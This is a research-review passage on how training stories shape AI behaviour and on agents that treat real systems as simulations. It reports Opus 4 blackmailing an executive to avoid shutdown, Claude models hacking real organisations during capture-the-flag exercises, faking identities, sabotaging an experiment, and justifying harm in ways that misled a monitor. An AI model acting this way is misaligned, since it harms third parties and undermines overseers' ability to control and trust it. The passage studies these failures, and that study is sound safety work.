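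A second collection of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, described an AI character's thoughts and feelings as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Many were about ordinary chats with users. Kutasov and colleagues added these stories to other documents, including essays and articles about the constitution. Training on the mixture reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the other documents alone. Training on a large, well-constructed set of constitutional documents that emphasised positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

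Kutasov and colleagues think stories help because a narrator can give a character's reasons as well as its actions. Their experiments with chat transcripts also suggest that reasons matter. Training a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on the best transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%.

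These experiments do not show whether fictional framing changes what a model keeps, because no model was trained on the same episodes presented as fact. The first experiment compared training with and without stories, and the fall from 65% to 19% came from training on stories and non-fiction together. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure which features of the stories mattered, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

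Still, the first experiment makes it unlikely that a fictional frame removes the whole effect. This makes sense if the model learns how an AI tends to act, because labelling a story as fiction rules out only the invented events, as it does for human readers. But the models did not fully identify with the character they had learned about. After training on the constitution, they answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

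### Descriptions of AI in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied what models read about AI from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, mostly ordinary web text. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with one acceptable and one misaligned option. The added documents covered the situations in some of these scenarios but not in others.

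| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing existing text about AI, and the benefit survived later training as an assistant. When both were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Bad examples did modest harm at first, but after the later training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. These results give only mixed support to the worry that gloomy writing about AI makes models misbehave. The models were also small and answered two-option questions, which is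 very different from testing whether a capable model would blackmail someone.

The added documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries. Tice and colleagues did not measure the effect of the fictional ones separately, but they tested two collections made up entirely of stories. One consisted of old novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of Huckleberry Finn with a steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was an invented marker. Both worked far less well than the main documents.

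This seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, but the stories had little in common. Tice and colleagues' stories contained a lot of plot and scenery, and the AI was often a minor character. Their main documents dealt directly with the kinds of choices in the test. Anthropic's second collection focused on the AI's own reasoning. The poor results from Tice and colleagues' stories therefore don't show that fiction teaches a model less than fact does.

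When the prompt told the model that it was the marked character, the model trained on stories about that character did make better choices than the ordinary model. Stories may therefore teach a model how one character behaves while changing its default persona much less. The evidence is weak because the researchers had also removed most other text about AI from that model's training data, which reduces misaligned choices by itself.

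### How well the lessons survive later training

Models usually get further training after the stories. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test of Tice and colleagues' method on a model similar to o4-mini, using fictional scenarios about AIs. Scenarios in which the AIs behaved badly made the model behave worse in similar situations, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

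The documents a model is trained on can influence it strongly when later training is ambiguous. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they learned from first. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how easily later training can weaken this influence. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

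In conversation, the model endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. If stories work like these documents, a few contrary examples in later training could undo much of what a model learned from the stories.

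## When an AI agent treats a real situation as a simulation

An AI agent is a language model with tools for sending emails, running programs or spending money. A chatbot that mistakes a real conversation for fiction writes the wrong words, but an agent that makes the same mistake may also take the wrong action. If it deletes a company's records because it thinks the company is invented, the records are still gone. Believing that a situation is fictional can protect the people affected only by changing what the agent does, and it may lead the agent to act worse.

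### Blackmail and the model's own verdict

In 2025, Anthropic tested how 16 models behaved as email agents in invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns from company messages that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down that afternoon. The researchers had closed off the honest ways of preventing the shutdown and repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs when its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's plans, and in 86% when it faced only the shutdown. No model blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat of shutdown and the goal conflict.

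The researchers then told Opus 4 in the prompt that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and that it should work out which before acting. The model stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and that it was an evaluation in 64.8%. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was an evaluation.

The retained effect would be about 0.12 if these statements were frames and the runs without a threat or conflict were the control. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written rather than assigning the statements, which causes the same problem as sorting viewers by whether they believed a picture was staged. In some runs, the model may have read the emails more carefully, which led it to notice how contrived they were and also to think harder about the consequences of blackmail.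 In others, it may already have been inclined to resist the shutdown and therefore treated the threat as real. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

The researchers controlled whether the model received the notice. The published percentages imply that it blackmailed Kyle in about 59 of the 107 "real" runs and 21 of the 324 "evaluation" runs. Even if it also did so in every run where it reached no verdict, the overall rate was at most 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. Asking the model to consider whether it was in a test therefore seems to have greatly reduced blackmail, though this doesn't show what the model would have done if the researchers had convinced it of either answer.

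Later models do better on these tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, partly through the training on principles and stories described above.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

The companies in the blackmail experiment were invented, and Opus 4 often said that it was in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models made the more dangerous mistake of attacking real organisations during what they had reason to think was an exercise.

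All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer in an invented scenario and find a hidden piece of information. Developers use these exercises, with the usual safeguards switched off, to learn how good a model is at hacking. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the environments, built by an outside partner, connected. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could search. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

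Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public library from which programmers install software. It tried hard to open an account there, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the code. All of them were apparently scanners that security companies use to check new software. One scanner leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the security company's database. The library removed the code within an hour.

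Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the hidden information on its assigned target, and then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the company's website in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost access to its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. While searching for the target elsewhere, it broke into the systems of an unrelated organisation. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.

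An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then entered a third party's computer and read one person's personal information. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but it usually wrote as if the machines it reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the other three.

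Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, before it had found the Opus 4.6 incident. The company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as intended. It said the faulty set-up had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three models, had stopped on its own.

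In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this, and that they pursued their task recklessly. It also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

### Changing the evidence and running the models again

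The September analysis relies heavily on resampling. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record of its run, sometimes after editing what it had just read or written, and counted how often it carried on. Because the researchers chose the frame, the results are better evidence of cause than the blackmail comparison.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Replays in which it carried on |
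|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | Added signs that it was simulated | About 45% |
| | Stated plainly that the machine was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | 100% |
| | Inserted "this is real" into its reasoning | 0% |
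| | Inserted "this is simulated" into its reasoning | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| | Added a record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| | Added a banner forbidding access | 23% |
| | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

The figures for Mythos 5 come from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it was no less likely to go ahead. Only the plain statement stopped it, and in 22% of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

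Whether the research model called the situation real or simulated seems to have mattered a great deal. This test exaggerates the effect of ordinary evidence, because the researchers wrote the conclusion into the model's reasoning. Inserting a neutral sentence also made the model stop somewhat more often, in 14% of replays. When restarted from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays (the first row for this model), which undermines the optimism of the July account. Anthropic points out that a small chance of stopping at each step could still make the model likely to stop eventually.

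The research model seems to have been more likely to give up than its attack suggests. When the researchers offered it a way out of an impossible task without penalty, it always took it within four turns of losing its target.

Opus 4.7 was mistaken about what the exercise allowed, not about whether the company was real. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to enter. But when the researchers asked who had given permission, it said every time that nobody had. This explains why further evidence that the company was real made no difference, while notices forbidding access did.

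### Honest mistake or convenient excuse

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It may have acted on an honest mistake, or it may have used the claim to justify something it was going to do anyway.

Several facts suggest that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. The prompt had told it that it was offline, and hacking exercises often include realistic details. The systems it reached showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged, presumably because most of its training text was older. Developers also train models largely in simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Mythos 5 did not try to hide what it had done, and it abandoned its original route when the researchers told it plainly that the machine was real.

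Other facts suggest that the belief in a simulation was an excuse. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the code on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and was close to zero by the time it published the code. Meanwhile, evidence that the internet was real accumulated, which should have made an honest investigator less sure of the simulation.

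Its answers also depended on who was asking and how. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as private, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

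Some of the evidence that Mythos 5 was making an excuse, rather than an honest mistake, is weaker than it looks. When the researchers showed each result from the run on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies took 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so in about 1% of cases. But the copies had not read a prompt saying that they were offline, so they had less reason to expect a simulation. The experiment that added signs of a real internet has a similar weakness. The signs made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that the target might be real, but when asked directly, it said its actions might affect real people in only 17% of replays, compared with 10% without the added signs. It may have noticed the signs without being convinced by them, which would fit an honest mistake.

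Anthropic also looked for doubts in the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates the activity into text. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool sometimes makes things up, so the company treats this result as a weak hint. Before discovering these incidents, Anthropic had reported in its general assessment of Mythos 5 that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that its reckless actions were transgressive.

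Part of the behaviour may be the model continuing an established pattern, rather than acting on a belief or making an excuse. A reminder to stay within the assigned systems made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns had followed it. Models tend to continue patterns in their context, as Liu and colleagues found with reckless advice, and by this stage the context contained many hours of attacks. Statements that everything was simulated could be part of the same pattern.

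Evidence from outside the company also points towards an excuse. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had its own incident with Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

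AISI at first found a "mixed picture" of whether the agent had thought it was in a fictional scenario. Its researchers then repeated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often called its targets simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't explain those attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

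The evidence suggests that Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation was at least partly a result of the course it had chosen, not just the reason for it. The model need not have been lying. People also persuade themselves of convenient things without noticing, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The research model's mistake looks more like an honest but biased error. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, drew the wrong conclusion from evidence that mostly pointed the other way, and admitted its bias when asked.

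Most of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which made the models, and it relies on other AI models to sort thousands of answers. Anthropic has therefore given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to records and staff to investigate the four incidents. METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. An October review by METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's August risk report.

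Anthropic gives a milder example of convenient reasoning, from a simulated business. Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, an agreement between competitors to keep prices up, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. No real customers overpaid, but the case suggests that a model can justify going against a principle it has stated even when it isn't mistaken about which systems it may enter.

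A model's justification can mislead whoever reads it, whether or not the model believes it. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through an AI monitor for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the record included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it included only the actions and their results. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and so nobody was being harmed.

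### The same exercise inside a simulation

To find out how common this behaviour is, Anthropic recreated the hacking exercise with a simulated internet and a task that could not be solved using only the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the AI auditor running the scenario actively tried to provoke bad behaviour.

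In every run where a model did severe harm, it described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. The newer models caused severe harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do harm when they did.

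This time, the models were right that they were in a simulation, so nobody could have been hurt. A model that attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation is much less worrying than one that attacks real companies, but the same model may not be able to tell the difference. Anthropic found the same reasoning in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In one, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card and reasoned that this was acceptable because it was in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. It was right about the sandbox, but the same reasoning would be dangerous in a real environment that only looked like one.

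Training doesn't seem to have rewarded this habit consistently, since it became less common as Mythos 5's training went on. But Anthropic had left out some exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task turns out to be impossible, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now calls the omission a mistake. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

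The reason the newer models improved is less certain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training explains the improvement, and that the alternative explanation is that the models realised they were being evaluated. If they did, they might behave worse in real work than the replication suggests.

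### Why the same thought can restrain or permit

Opus 4 blackmailed less often when its output described the situation as a test, whereas the newer models did severe harm only when their output described theirs as a simulation. This difference may arise because the two descriptions can imply different things about what the model should do. Calling the blackmail scenario a test suggests that someone is checking whether the agent behaves well, so the expected response is restraint. If a hacking exercise is a simulation, that suggests the targets aren't real and someone wants to see whether the agent can break in, which makes an attack the expected response. The people who shocked Slater's virtual woman were in a similar position, because the experimenter wanted them to continue and they knew that nobody would be hurt.

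On this view, whether a fictional frame makes an agent safer or more dangerous depends on what the agent thinks the exercise is for and whom it thinks it can hurt. The replays of the research model support the part about whom it can hurt, since the researchers themselves inserted the claim that the environment was simulated. The part about purpose still rests on runs that Opus 4 sorted by its own statements. The experiments also used different models and tasks. To test the explanation, researchers could put one model in a single scenario and tell it, at random, that they were checking its honesty, that they were checking its hacking skills on a sealed network, or that everything was real. If the explanation is right, harm should be rarest when the model thinks they are checking its honesty and most common when it thinks they are checking its hacking skills.

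Suspecting a test may sometimes make little difference to what an agent does. Lynch and colleagues placed 12 models in an invented AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, including 7 of the 12 where it mentioned that it might be in a test and 4 of the 8 where it didn't. Twenty runs are too few to rule out an effect in either direction.

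Claude models seem to be acting more often on the suspicion that a situation is a test. According to a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of the records in Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. For three other recent models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

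This leaves evaluators unsure how to treat a model that misbehaves after correctly writing that nothing around it is real, because it might have been more careful with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the misbehaviour as important evidence of a failure anyway. The incidents support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 used the same reasoning when the companies were real.
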